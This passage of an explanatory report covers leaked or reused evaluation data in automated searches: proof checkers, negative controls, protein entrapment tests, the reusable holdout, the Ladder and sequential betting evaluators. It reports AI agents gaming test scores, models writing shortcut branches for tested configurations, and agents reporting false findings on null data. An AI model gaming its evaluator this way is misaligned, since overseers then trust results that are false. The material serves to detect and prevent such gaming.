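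Some of the agents studied by Wen and colleagues gamed the test even though they received only overall scores, perhaps because they submitted lists of predictions, which an agent can change a few at a time to see whether the score goes up. Bertran and colleagues scored trained models, which are much harder to adjust one answer at a time. Gallego's agents received even more detailed feedback, with a separate speed for every configuration.

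**The real improvements were large.** The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested was 26 points more accurate than AlexNet, an early model, so noise of 0.2 points couldn't reverse their order. Large effects probably also help explain why 70% of Gallego's kernel gains carried over despite the tiny test sets. In trading, by contrast, even a good factor is hard to tell from a useless one after 60 days.

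Image recognition also has few null candidates, since nearly every submitted program can recognise images. The aim is usually to find the best program, and inflating all the scores equally doesn't change which one that is. With drugs or trading signals, the aim is to find out whether a candidate works at all, and the same inflation can make useless ones pass. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore good evidence about rankings on large tests, but weak evidence about searches in which most candidates are null.

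### Evaluators that check exactly

The evaluators discussed so far estimate quality from a sample, so a bad candidate always has some chance of passing. A proof checker instead takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A false statement has no valid proof, so it has no chance of passing.

The bound on adaptive search multiplies a bad candidate's chance of passing by 2ᵏ, so if that chance is zero, it stays zero. An AI system can submit a million failed proofs to a proof checker and learn from every error message without making a false theorem pass. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore need no holdout and no correction for the number of attempts.

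A test on selected cases can look exact when it isn't. Gallego's harness checked every program's answers, bit for bit in the cryptographic tasks, but two faulty programs passed because it tried only a few configurations. Checking every possible input would have been exact. That is practical for a function of two 8-bit numbers, which has 65,536 inputs, but not for most programs.

The remaining risk with a proof checker is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that every trading rule of a certain kind loses money, but defines the kind so narrowly that no rule belongs to it. The theorem is true but applies to no actual rule. A formula copied from a textbook may also change its meaning in the proof assistant Lean, which treats 1/0 as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers.

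Search can make this worse if the proposer also writes the formal statement. A faulty version may be easier to prove, and the loop keeps whatever passes. People can prevent this by finalizing the statement before the search starts and checking its definitions.

Lean checked Gallego's feedback-bit bound, but the bound assumes that the evaluator draws its configurations at random. Gallego's own tasks used configurations chosen in advance, so the bound guarantees nothing about their scores.

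### When is reuse tolerable?

For evaluators that estimate from a sample, Sun and colleagues give a formula for the smallest improvement that their strict evaluator can reliably detect on a reused pass/fail test:

Δ = √(2*dL*/*n*)

Here *d* is the share of test cases on which the old and new systems get different results, and *L* is ln(2/δ), where δ is the error probability allowed for this one comparison. The formula applies when the proposer learns only which candidate, if any, the evaluator accepted. δ has to account for every sequence of verdicts that could have occurred, so it shrinks as the search goes on.

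Suppose the evaluator compares eight candidates per round, allows a 5% chance of any false admission in the whole search, and finds different results on 5% of the cases. *L* is then about 7 in the first round and 36 in round 100 after three admissions:

| Test cases | Smallest detectable gain, round 1 | Round 100, after three admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |

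The feedback-bit bound requires a margin of about 4 points for 50 yes-or-no replies on 10,000 cases, and about 15 points for 50 exact accuracy scores. Researchers have measured much less inflation, mostly between 0 and 3 points when the proposer saw only overall scores.

Reuse is therefore tolerable under these conditions:

- The proposer has seen none of the test cases and can't adjust its answers to them one at a time.
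- The test has about 10,000 independent cases or more. Several hundred recordings of one person are closer to one case than to several hundred.
- The claimed gain is larger than Δ if the proposer receives only verdicts. If it receives overall scores, a gain of more than 3 points is probably real on a test of this size, but only a gain above the feedback-bit margin has a guarantee.
- Competing candidates have had the same number of tries on the test set.
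- If the user needs only a good final system, its score on unused data is close to its score on the reused test. In the simplest search by Sun and colleagues, the reused test overstated the final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and by 0.15 with 10,000. A user who needs every admission to be real should also check the share of false ones, which was still about 17% with 10,000 examples.

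## How can leakage be detected?

Reusing a test is safe only if the proposer hasn't learned the test cases, and an operator can't tell from a good score whether it has. The operator can trace where the outcomes went, run the search on data that contains no effect, plant candidates whose truth is known, or score the admitted candidates on fresh data. These checks are listed roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most, and each one catches leaks that others miss.

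### Tracing what each part could have known

The easiest test is to list every component of the search, including the people, with the outcomes each could have used and when. For the composite signal, the list would show that the model received 100 scores from the two test years before it proposed the composite.

Sharma recommends tracing how information flows through the analysis, not only asking whether data preparation came before the split. The steps to check first are those that use outcomes, including tuning a decision threshold.

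Software can detect some leakage. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) describes a program that reads analysis code without running it and follows the data from step to step. It reports a leak if the training and test data overlap, if the training data contain something computed from the test data, or if the project has no test data used only once. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds a check of the records themselves for near-perfect matches between the training and test sets.

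Searching an agent's logs for suspicious words is also quick to run, but someone has to read the hits. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, scanned everything its agents could read during seven tasks. The scan produced 348 hits, and human readers found that none was a real leak. For example, it flagged the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had invented. Even a deliberately oversensitive scan like this one finds only the wordings that someone thought to list.

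Tracing can't show what a language model remembers from its training text or how much a leak affects the results. To measure the effect, the operator can close the suspected channel and rerun the analysis on the same data splits. Korkmaz (2026) made this comparison in *bioLeak*, a software package for biomedical researchers, using gene-activity data from several studies. Over 20 paired runs, the average AUC was 0.79 with the leak and 0.61 without it.

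### Scores that are too good

An implausible score suggests leakage without any extra testing, as with the Sharpe ratio of 34.7 for the strategy that used the next day's return. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends a further test for leakage whenever a model does better than expected. Korkmaz's package also flags any variable that predicts the outcome almost perfectly on its own.

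Small leaks and leaks in easy tasks produce no such warning. When Sharma replaced each category with its average outcome, calculated with the test records included, the AUC rose by 0.098 on a data set about extramarital affairs. The same mistake had no effect on a wine data set, because the model without the leak was already almost perfect.

### Running the whole search on data with no effect

The measurement Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend is a negative control, in which the operator runs the entire discovery procedure, including the search, on data with nothing to find. Any finding the procedure admits is therefore false.

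He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much the search adds. They simulated experiments on records from real databases, assigning a treatment at random and giving it no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments. In each experiment, the model had ten rounds to change how it adjusted for differences between subjects, and it saw the estimated effect after every round.

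The models reported a significant effect in 11.1% of the experiments, against a nominal rate of 5%. Their first analyses, chosen before they had seen any results, were significant in 7.5%. The search therefore added about 3.6 points, and the other 2.5 points of the excess have some other cause. A control without the search would have missed the larger part of the problem. If the control had included the search but no baseline, the search would have seemed responsible for the whole excess.

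### How many control runs are enough?

Suppose an evaluator is supposed to admit 5% of null candidates. The operator runs the whole procedure on 100 independent null data sets, each ending in one submission, and the evaluator admits 20. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of 20 or more admissions would be

P(*X* ≥ 20) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 20 to 100,

which is about one in ten million. The real rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The control shows that the evaluator admits too much, but not whether the cause is leakage or a badly set threshold.

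Suppose the evaluator admits none of 60 null candidates. If its true rate of admitting null candidates were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 null candidates with no admissions.

That many control runs can be too expensive. The nine-agent search for weak-to-strong training methods cost about $18,000, so 60 runs of that size would cost more than $1 million. Detecting a large leak takes far fewer runs. An evaluator that admits 64% of null candidates, as in the best-of-20 example, has a 94% chance of admitting at least two in five runs, compared with 2% for an evaluator whose true rate is 5%.

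These calculations treat each run as one observation, however many candidates it produces, because candidates from the same run share the same data and search. If the evaluator is supposed to keep the FDR at or below 5%, at most 5% of null runs should admit any candidates, since every admission in a null run is false.

### What controls have shown about research agents

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and then judged whether it would beat the historical average on later data. In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted the returns. The agents nevertheless expected to beat the average in these shares of them:

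| Agent | Null samples with a positive verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% |
| Standard regression test, corrected for the number of predictors | 8% |

Nobody had told the agents what error rate to aim for, so these figures measure how little evidence they required. The standard test is a useful comparison because these null samples were by chance more misleading than usual. At least one predictor looked significant before correction in 51% of the 80 main samples, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation.

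Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, made negative controls from real data. They took 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column separately to destroy all relationships between columns. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the original and the shuffled version of each data set 100 times, answering on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

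Six of the 11 data sets failed at least one of the study's two checks. In five of them, the agent's average answer was "no", so repeated analysis would not have produced a false finding, though a single run could have. In the sixth, on Californian schools, the agent leaned towards "yes" with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped considerably with those it gave for shuffled data. A data set on mortgages passed with a lower average, 53.5, because the overlap was much smaller.

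When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking for a confidence estimate didn't help. On shuffled data, a supervising agent's guesses about how often a repeat analysis would give a higher answer correlated at only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

### How a negative control can mislead

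A shuffled-label control can miss a leak if the labels are shuffled too late. In the example with 5,000 useless genes, the researcher chose 20 genes using everyone's data and got 98% accuracy. If the researcher shuffles the disease labels and then repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of genes, accuracy will again be about 98%. A result that good on random labels exposes the leak. If the researcher keeps the original 20 genes and shuffles the labels afterwards, accuracy will be about 50% and the control will appear to pass.

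Shuffling likewise reveals look-ahead only if the operator shuffles the data before building the signal. Suppose a trading signal is the average return over five days, including the day it is supposed to predict. If the operator shuffles the daily returns and then builds the signal, the average still includes the target day's return. Its correlation with that return is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which over 500 days is ten standard errors from zero. Building the signal before shuffling the returns removes this correlation, so the leak goes undetected.

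*PRAISE* recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining the model. A variable that contains the outcome can pass this test, because a model trained on shuffled labels does not learn to use the variable. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends rerunning the whole pipeline, which is safer as long as the shuffle comes before any step that uses the outcomes.

A shuffling test can miss a leak if it shuffles the wrong units. If each patient has three records with the same diagnosis, a model can score well by recognising patients who appear in both the training and test sets. Shuffling the diagnoses record by record hides this leak, because a patient's records no longer share a diagnosis. The leak remains if the diagnoses are shuffled by patient, because each patient's records still match.

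A quicker control trains the model once on the true outcomes and shuffles them only when scoring its predictions. Korkmaz points out that this control can't distinguish leakage from real skill, since either one makes the model score better on the true outcomes than on shuffled ones. It also gave false alarms in 7.8% of clean simulations with no real effect, above the nominal 5%.

**Removing the information that leaked.** In Korkmaz's simulations without a real effect, the control almost always caught leaks that contained the outcome itself, such as an average of each patient's outcomes. But it did no better than chance at catching future biomarker values, because these predict the outcome only if biomarkers and outcomes are related, and in these simulations they weren't. Tracing the dates of the biomarker values would catch this leak.

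**Hiding memory.** A model that remembers the March 2020 market crash can't use that memory when the history is shuffled, so it passes the control. Detecting memory requires the tests described earlier, which use events from after the training cutoff or altered facts. Rewolinski and colleagues changed the column names. An agent that relies on what it has read about class sizes may change its answer when the column is called "feature3". The agent's conclusions tended to change most when they assigned the existing names to the wrong columns.

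Null data can accidentally contain a pattern that models can exploit. Liu built an early set of null samples by recombining stretches of leftover variation from real returns. The supply was limited, so some sequences repeated, and some of the agents' models used these repeats to forecast the next return. The held-out test couldn't expose this because the same sequences also occurred in the held-out months. Liu therefore used freshly generated random numbers for the main error rates.

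### Planting known truths

An evaluator that rejects everything passes every negative control, so the operator also has to plant real effects to test whether the evaluator can recognise them. Qu and colleagues did this with their invented market. In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng added a comparison that shows whether an evaluator selects well or just admits fewer candidates.

Each simulated search had 40 trading strategies, five of them real, and 322 days of data. One rule, the pure search, always adopted the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio. Zheng's gate adopted the best strategy that passed four criteria: steady profits across sub-periods, profits that didn't depend on the five best days, enough observations, and a DSR of at least 0.95. If none passed, it adopted nothing.

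The third rule was the control. It took the pure search's choice and adopted it or not at random, as often as the gate adopted something. If the gate's adoptions are false as often as these random ones, its criteria add no information. The first column shows the average *t*-statistic of a real strategy:

| Strength of real strategies | Pure search: false | Searches in which the gate adopted | Gate: false | Random admission: false |
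|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% | 100% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% | 1% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zheng concludes that the gate is informative when signals are weak, but the first row is poor evidence for this. With 400 repetitions, an adoption rate of 1.7% is about seven adoptions, so the 40% comes from only two or three false ones. Random admission's 100% is also an accident of small numbers. It adopts the pure search's choices at random, so its true rate must be the same 59%. With so few adoptions, the difference between 40% and 59% could easily be chance.

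The second row is much better evidence. The gate made about 19 adoptions, and none were false. If 24% of its adoptions were false on average, it would have no false ones among 19 only about 0.5% of the time. In a second simulation, built on the returns of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds, the gate made 29 adoptions at a similar strength. One of them (about 3%) was false, compared with 19% for the pure search.

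Above a strength of about 2.5, the gate has almost no errors left to prevent. In the simulation with fund returns, 2% of the pure search's choices were false at this level. The gate eliminated these false choices but adopted nothing in 61% of the searches.

This boundary is hard to use because it depends on the true strength of the real strategies, which nobody observes. The best of 35 useless strategies will typically have a *t*-statistic of about 2.1 by luck. The boundary also assumes that one strategy in eight is real. If none were real, every strategy the pure search chose would be false, however high its score.

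### A gate that rejected everything

Zheng's most useful result came from a mistake in the gate, which at first used each strategy's total return, including the part that came from the market as a whole. The market's daily volatility was about 2.1%, while the strategies' own was 0.7%. A real strategy with a *t*-statistic of 4.0 therefore appeared to have one of about 1.3, and the gate rejected every candidate, whether real or not.

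This gate would have passed a negative control perfectly, and its operator might have concluded that the candidates were bad. The planted strategies exposed the fault. When Zheng subtracted the market's return first, the gate adopted a real strategy of the same strength in 98% of searches, with no false adoptions. Zheng recommends reporting how often each criterion rejects planted real candidates and planted null ones.

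Liu also planted real predictors and compared the agents with a standard test. Terra detected the strongest planted predictor in 84% of samples, compared with 56% for the test, but Terra also gave many more false positives. When Liu loosened the test to match each agent's false-positive rate, none of the three commercial agents clearly detected more than the test did. Qwen gave positive verdicts in 44% of these samples and in 40% of comparable null samples, so its verdicts were almost uninformative.

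### Entrapment in protein research

Biologists have planted nulls in real data for years. To identify the proteins in a sample, they cut the proteins into short chains called peptides and measure the peptides in a mass spectrometer. Software then compares the measurements to a database of known sequences and reports the matches, often with a claimed FDR of 1%.

In an entrapment test, researchers add sequences to the database that can't be in the sample, either taken from another species or made by shuffling real sequences. The planted sequences aren't labeled for the software, so it treats them like the rest, and every one it reports is a false discovery.

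Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, explain how to turn the count into an error rate. Let *N*_E be the number of planted sequences reported, *N*_T the number of ordinary ones reported, and *r* the ratio of planted to ordinary sequences in the database. Then

lower bound = *N*_E / (*N*_T + *N*_E)

upper bound = *N*_E (1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*_T + *N*_E)

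The lower bound counts only the wrong matches to planted sequences. The upper bound adds an estimate of the wrong matches to ordinary sequences. If half the database is planted and the software reports 10,000 matches, 80 of them to planted sequences, the bounds are 0.8% and 1.6%. A claimed FDR of 1% falls between them, so the test can't confirm or refute it.

Of 17 published entrapment tests that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three used a method that could show the claimed rate was correct. Several of the others treated a low lower bound as proof.

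Wen and colleagues then tested three widely used programs on up to ten data sets, using a tighter upper bound that pairs each planted sequence with an ordinary one. These are some of the results for two of them at a claimed FDR of 1%:

| Data set | DIA-NN: peptides | DIA-NN: proteins | Spectronaut: peptides | Spectronaut: proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 0.6–1.0% | 1.2–1.4% | 0.8–1.5% | 1.3–1.6% |
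| Human cells | 0.9–1.7% | 2.1–2.6% | 0.7–1.3% | 2.0–3.0% |
| Single cell | 2.3–4.7% | 2.0–3.5% | 3.8–7.6% | 3.0–5.6% |

The claimed error rate for proteins was too low in 21 of the 24 combinations of program and data set. The third program, EncyclopeDIA, had the highest protein error rates, with lower bounds of 3.2% to 6.7%. On the single-cell data, DIA-NN reported about 48% more peptides than it would have at a true error rate of 1%.

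Other researchers have objected that shuffled sequences make the test circular, because many programs also use shuffled sequences to estimate their error rates. This objection matters less for programs that fail the test. A lower bound requires only that the planted sequences be absent from the sample, so a lower bound of 3.8% is strong evidence against a claimed error rate of 1%, however the researchers made the sequences. But the test doesn't show what caused the excess errors, and leakage is only one possible cause.

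Entrapment fails when a search discards most of the planted null proteins early. Some searches first remove proteins with little support, then search again among the rest. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) shows that the first step removes most planted proteins, since only wrong matches can support them. Few remain to catch errors in the second step, so the error rate looks acceptable when it isn't.

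Yi and Fu solve this by tying each planted protein to a real one, so that the first step keeps or discards both. In 100 simulations with known answers, their method gave accurate error rates, while the usual method made a faulty search look sound. A discovery system that screens its ideas before testing them could have the same problem, because the screen might remove most of the planted nulls and leave too few to test the final evaluator.

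### Scoring admitted candidates on fresh data

The last test is to score the admitted candidates on data that played no part in the search. The time this takes depends on the field. Testing a program on a new input size takes minutes, while testing a trading strategy may require years of new prices.

Agents rarely make such checks on their own. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) gave four coding agents 40 open-ended research tasks, and a language model scored the evidence for their claims. The agents earned about 2 of 15 points for testing controls and almost none of the 10 points for confirming a result on other data sets.

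Fresh data can reveal the FDR of a whole list even when they can't settle each case. Suppose a fresh test detects 80% of real effects and passes 5% of null candidates. If a share *q* of the admitted candidates passes it, then

FDR ≈ (0.80 − *q*) / 0.75

In Colquhoun's example, the first test admitted 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones. A second test would pass about 66 of these 125 drugs (53%), which implies the correct FDR of 36%. With the leak that let 20% of the useless drugs through the first test, only about 28% of the admitted drugs would pass the second, which implies an FDR of 69%.

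Scoring earlier versions of a candidate can show when a problem began. Gallego did this for three kernel searches, running each successive winner on the held-out configuration after the search had ended. The measured and held-out speeds moved together until a shortcut entered the program. After that, the measured speed kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the program either ran slower than the original or gave wrong answers.

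The fresh data also have to come from outside the faulty process. Testing on held-out years didn't expose the strategy that used the next day's return, but live trading would have exposed it immediately.

### Leakage, luck or a changed world?

A lower score on fresh data doesn't prove leakage. The candidate may have been the luckiest of many, or the world may have changed. Three comparisons help to separate these explanations:

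| Comparison | Luck in selection | Leakage | Changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the candidate on new data from the same period and population | Falls by about as much as the number of tries explains | Can fall by much more | Stays about the same |
| Score other candidates, chosen in advance, on later data | Stay about the same | Stay about the same | Often fall too |
| Close the suspected channel and repeat the search on the old data | Best score stays high | Best score falls | Best score stays high |

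The size of the fall often helps distinguish a leak from luck. The composite noise signal would fall from 8 to about 0, but luck among 100 tries explains a fall of only about 2.5. In Gencay's honest search, the winner's Sharpe ratio fell by 1.51, from 1.69 to 0.18. Luck among 102 tries explains about 1.21 of that, and the remaining 0.30 is well within the noise, so the fall gives no reason to suspect a leak. This comparison also requires a complete log of tries.

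The timing of a finding's decline can also help detect leakage. McLean and Pontiff (2016), cited in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. The returns were 26% lower on data outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. Luck and leakage in the original studies can explain at most the 26% drop. The further drop after publication could be due to investors who read the studies and traded on them.

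The best of the three comparisons is between searches with the suspected channel open and with it closed. Both use old data, so a change in the world can't explain a difference in their scores. Gallego closed the channel by removing the disclosed configurations from the task descriptions. The operator should repeat both searches several times, since the scores from two runs of the same search can differ by as much as the leak would change them.

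## How can an evaluator be kept from leaking, and what does that cost?

Closing a leak after a search has finished means paying for the search again. An operator can avoid this by deciding beforehand what the proposer may learn from the data that will certify its candidates. The main designs differ in what they let through:

| Design | What the proposer learns from the certifying data | Main cost |
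|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Nothing until the search is over | One answer per data set |
| Reusable holdout | Whether a result also holds on the holdout, plus a blurred score if it doesn't | A very large holdout |
| Ladder | A new score only when a candidate clearly beats the best so far | No news of small gains |
| Blind analysis | Everything except the final result | Mistakes that surface late are hard to correct |
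| Restricted operations | Past outcomes only | Some ideas can't be expressed |
| Scoring on later outcomes | Every verdict, because the next candidate faces new data | Waiting |

### Sealed tests

The operator opens a sealed test once, after the search has ended. Because the proposer saw no results from it during the search, an ordinary significance test of the final candidate is valid however long the search ran. If the candidate fails and the search resumes, the operator needs a new sealed test.

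Gallego draws two lessons from the kernel experiments about what to seal. The first is to choose a property with too many possible values to list. Several models wrote special branches for standard sizes and moduli, but none wrote one for the distribution of the input data when the held-out test changed it. The second is to measure performance as well as correctness. Of the 16 programs whose gains didn't carry over, 14 still gave correct answers, so those 14 would have passed a sealed test of correctness alone.

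### The reusable holdout

A search that needs many answers would use up many sealed tests. Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this situation. The analyst can do anything with a training set, but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which answers questions about averages, such as a model's accuracy.

1. The operator sets a threshold (0.01, for example), a noise level and a budget of failures.
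2. Thresholdout computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the gap between them is below the threshold, which itself has some random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training average. The analyst could already compute that number, so the reply reveals only that the two averages are close.
4. If the gap is larger, Thresholdout returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from the budget.
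5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the model from the first section builds its composite signal this way, with a threshold larger than the usual chance gap. Each noise signal scores near zero on both sets, so the model receives only training scores, which don't show which signals happened to do well on the holdout. It can still use those scores to reverse and average the signals, but the composite will do well in training and no better than chance on the holdout, and Thresholdout will report the gap.

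The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − β, every reply is within τ of the true average until the budget runs out. For *m* questions and a budget of *B* failures, the required number of records grows as

ln(*m*/β)/τ² × min( *B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ)) )

The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of failures only with about the square of that size. Nakkiran and Błasiok point to this limit on bad hypotheses and propose their Generic Holdout, which accepts a wider class of hypotheses, for confirming results before publication.

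Because of the constants in the proof, the guarantee requires a large holdout. For 1,000 questions, ten failures, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 17 million records. Using a fresh sample for every question would take about 530 records per question, or 530,000 in total. By these formulas, the reusable holdout needs less data than fresh samples only beyond roughly 32,000 questions. The proof covers the worst possible analyst, so a much smaller holdout may work well against an ordinary one, but then the operator has no guarantee.

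### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit feedback in a different way. They wanted a public leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that contestants couldn't overfit, and noticed that it only has to be right about the best submission so far. Their algorithm needs one setting, a step size:

1. Compute the error rate of the new submission on the holdout.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
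3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so most replies contain nothing new. With a step of 5 percentage points, about 360 bits can record all the replies to 1,000 submissions, whereas exact scores on 10,000 test cases could carry about 13,000 bits. The feedback-bit margin is about 11 points with the step and 68 with exact scores, although the step itself can add up to 5 points of error.

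After *k* submissions scored on *n* cases, the Ladder's error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). A leaderboard that publishes every score can be wrong by about √(*k*/*n*), and no method can guarantee an error below about √(log(*k*)/*n*).

Blum and Hardt tested this with an attack that works like the composite signal. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the combined answers should score about 61% on the leaderboard and 50% on new data. In their simulations, the attack strongly biased an ordinary leaderboard but biased the Ladder only slightly.

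For that test they used a version that sets its own step, publishing a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. They call its significance test a heuristic because the test ignores adaptation and the number of tries. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there, and the evidence that it helps comes from the attack.

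The Ladder has two drawbacks for automated search. An agent can't distinguish a gain of half a step from no gain, so a search that advances by small edits may stall. Parallel agents also weaken its protection if each has its own leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. By that rule, nine agents that share their results would need about nine times the data unless they all used a single Ladder.

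### Blind analysis

Particle physicists often hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method. At Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment, which measures how muons wobble in a magnetic field, people outside the collaboration hid the exact frequency of the experiment's clock from the team. The team could check its data and compare methods, but it couldn't compute the final value, so it couldn't steer the analysis towards an expected one. It learned the frequency in 2021, after settling the analysis.

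A secret offset works well when there is one number to measure. A search that compares many candidates needs more protection. If an operator added the same offset to all 100 noise scores, the model could still pick out the signals that scored above average and build its composite from them. Each score would need its own offset, which comes close to hiding the scores altogether. A team that finds a mistake after unblinding also has to correct it knowing which way the correction moves the result.

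### Making look-ahead impossible to express

None of these designs stops a candidate from containing the outcome. Gencay addresses this by having the agent assemble a strategy from approved features and operations instead of writing code. The agent can shift a data series back in time but not forward. The program that runs the strategy applies a signal only from the day after it was computed, and chooses the tradable shares from past trading volumes. A separate check rejects any outside data that ignores publication delays.

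The restrictions limit the agent less than one might expect. The program checks each step as the agent takes it and returns an error message the agent can act on. In searches of 100 proposals each, GPT-4.1 made 99 valid proposals and Claude Sonnet 5 made 80. In an earlier setup without such checks, all 60 proposals had invalid names or settings. The operations could also reproduce a human trader's working system in 84 linked steps.

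The protection works only if the approved list is correct, because one wrongly approved feature would leak into every strategy that used it. The list also can't remove what a model has learned about the test years or correct for luck.

### A bet on each candidate

The frozen evaluator of Qu and colleagues lets the proposer read every verdict, because each new factor faces only days that haven't happened yet. It turns the evidence for a factor into money in a betting game. The factor starts with capital of 1, and each day the evaluator multiplies the capital by

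1 + λ*X*

where *X* is that day's correlation between the factor's ranking and the shares' returns, and λ is the stake. The evaluator sets the stake before the day's outcome arrives and caps it at about 0.8, so the capital can never reach zero. With a stake of 0.8, a correlation of 0.10 adds 8% to the capital, and a correlation of −0.10 removes 8%.

If the factor is useless, the expected value of *X* is zero or less, so the capital isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For example, if 1,000 useless factors each start with a capital of 1, and betting on each stops when its capital reaches 20, their expected total can't exceed the initial 1,000, so on average at most 50 reach 20. An evaluator can therefore check the capital every day, admit the factor if it reaches 20, and keep the chance that a useless factor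 is admitted to at most 5%.

The proof holds only if a useless factor has no expected gain on any day, given what happened before. Real correlations can violate this condition if good days tend to follow good days, because the bet can then profit from the pattern. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, a moderate pattern of this kind raised the rate of false admissions over ten years from about 2% to 6%, and a strong one raised it to 15%. Subtracting the predictable part of each day's result before betting brought the rate back to between 1.8% and 2.4%. The proof covers only the adjusted series, so the error rate for a factor's unadjusted average edge has been measured in simulations but isn't guaranteed.

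### A bar for many candidates

With hundreds of candidates, a bar of 20 would let too many useless ones through. Qu and colleagues use a rule called online e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. They reserve 2,000 places in advance, and every submitted factor permanently takes one. For *k* factors to be on the admitted list, each must have reached capital of

2,000 / (0.05 × *k*) = 40,000 / *k*

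The rule admits the largest group of factors in which every member's capital meets the bar for a group of that size. Suppose factor A has capital of 45,000 and factor B has 25,000. Only A meets the bar of 40,000 for one admission, but both meet the bar of 20,000 for two, so the evaluator admits both. If B had only 15,000, the evaluator would admit A, and betting would continue for B. An admitted factor's capital stays frozen for this calculation, so later losses don't undo the admission.

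This keeps the FDR at or below 5%. If the list has *k* factors, each has capital of at least 2,000/(0.05*k*), so 1/*k* is at most 0.05/2,000 times its capital. Each useless factor on the list adds 1/*k* to the false share, so the false share is at most 0.05/2,000 times the total capital of those factors. A useless factor's expected capital is at most 1, and at most 2,000 factors are useless, so the expected false share is at most 5%. The calculation doesn't assume that the factors are independent, so a proposer that resubmits near-copies of a rejected factor uses up its places without raising this bound.

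### Four conditions

The guarantee holds for any proposer, including one that rewrites its own program, under four conditions:

1. The evaluator sets every stake, and any weights on the candidates, using only information from before that day.
2. It scores each candidate only on outcomes from after submission.
3. The set of possible candidates stays fixed for the period the guarantee covers.
4. The proposer chooses each candidate without any information about its later outcomes beyond what anyone could have known at submission.

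The operator can enforce the first three. The fourth holds in a live run, but may fail when a language model replays years that its training text covers. Suppose the model proposes a factor in a replay of 2018 because its training text showed that the factor did well until 2021. The model has then chosen the factor using the same results the evaluator is waiting for, so even a useless factor with a lucky streak can pass. Qu and colleagues therefore treat their language-model results on Chinese shares as a record of what happened in the replay, not as results covered by the guarantee.

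### The cost in time

Capital grows slowly because daily correlations are so noisy. If a factor has edge μ and its daily correlation has standard deviation σ, the logarithm of its capital grows by about λμ − λ²σ²/2 per day. With σ at 0.12 and a stake of 0.8, this gives the following expected waits in trading days:

| Edge | One candidate alone (bar of 20) | 100th admission (bar of 400) | First admission (bar of 40,000) |
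|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 154 | 309 | 546 |
| 0.015 | 405 | 811 | 1,434 |

The lower edge is the threshold Qu and colleagues use for a worthwhile factor. A factor at that threshold may need nearly six years of trading to be the first one admitted, and even with the best possible stake, the wait would be 1,356 days. A campaign used about 490 of the 2,000 reserved places, and reserving that many instead would shorten the wait by only 191 days.

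In the ten years of Chinese data, the median wait for a good factor that the frozen evaluator admitted was about 500 trading days, or two years. The median wait was 122 to 214 days under the looser evaluators.

### The cost in returns

Qu and colleagues also built portfolios from the admitted factors. After trading costs, the frozen evaluator's portfolios had Sharpe ratios of 0.33 to 0.50. Portfolios built by admitting every factor after 126 days, with no test, had ratios of 0.59 to 0.77 and ranked first for every start year, even though they contained many more false admissions. Qu and colleagues give two reasons for this result.

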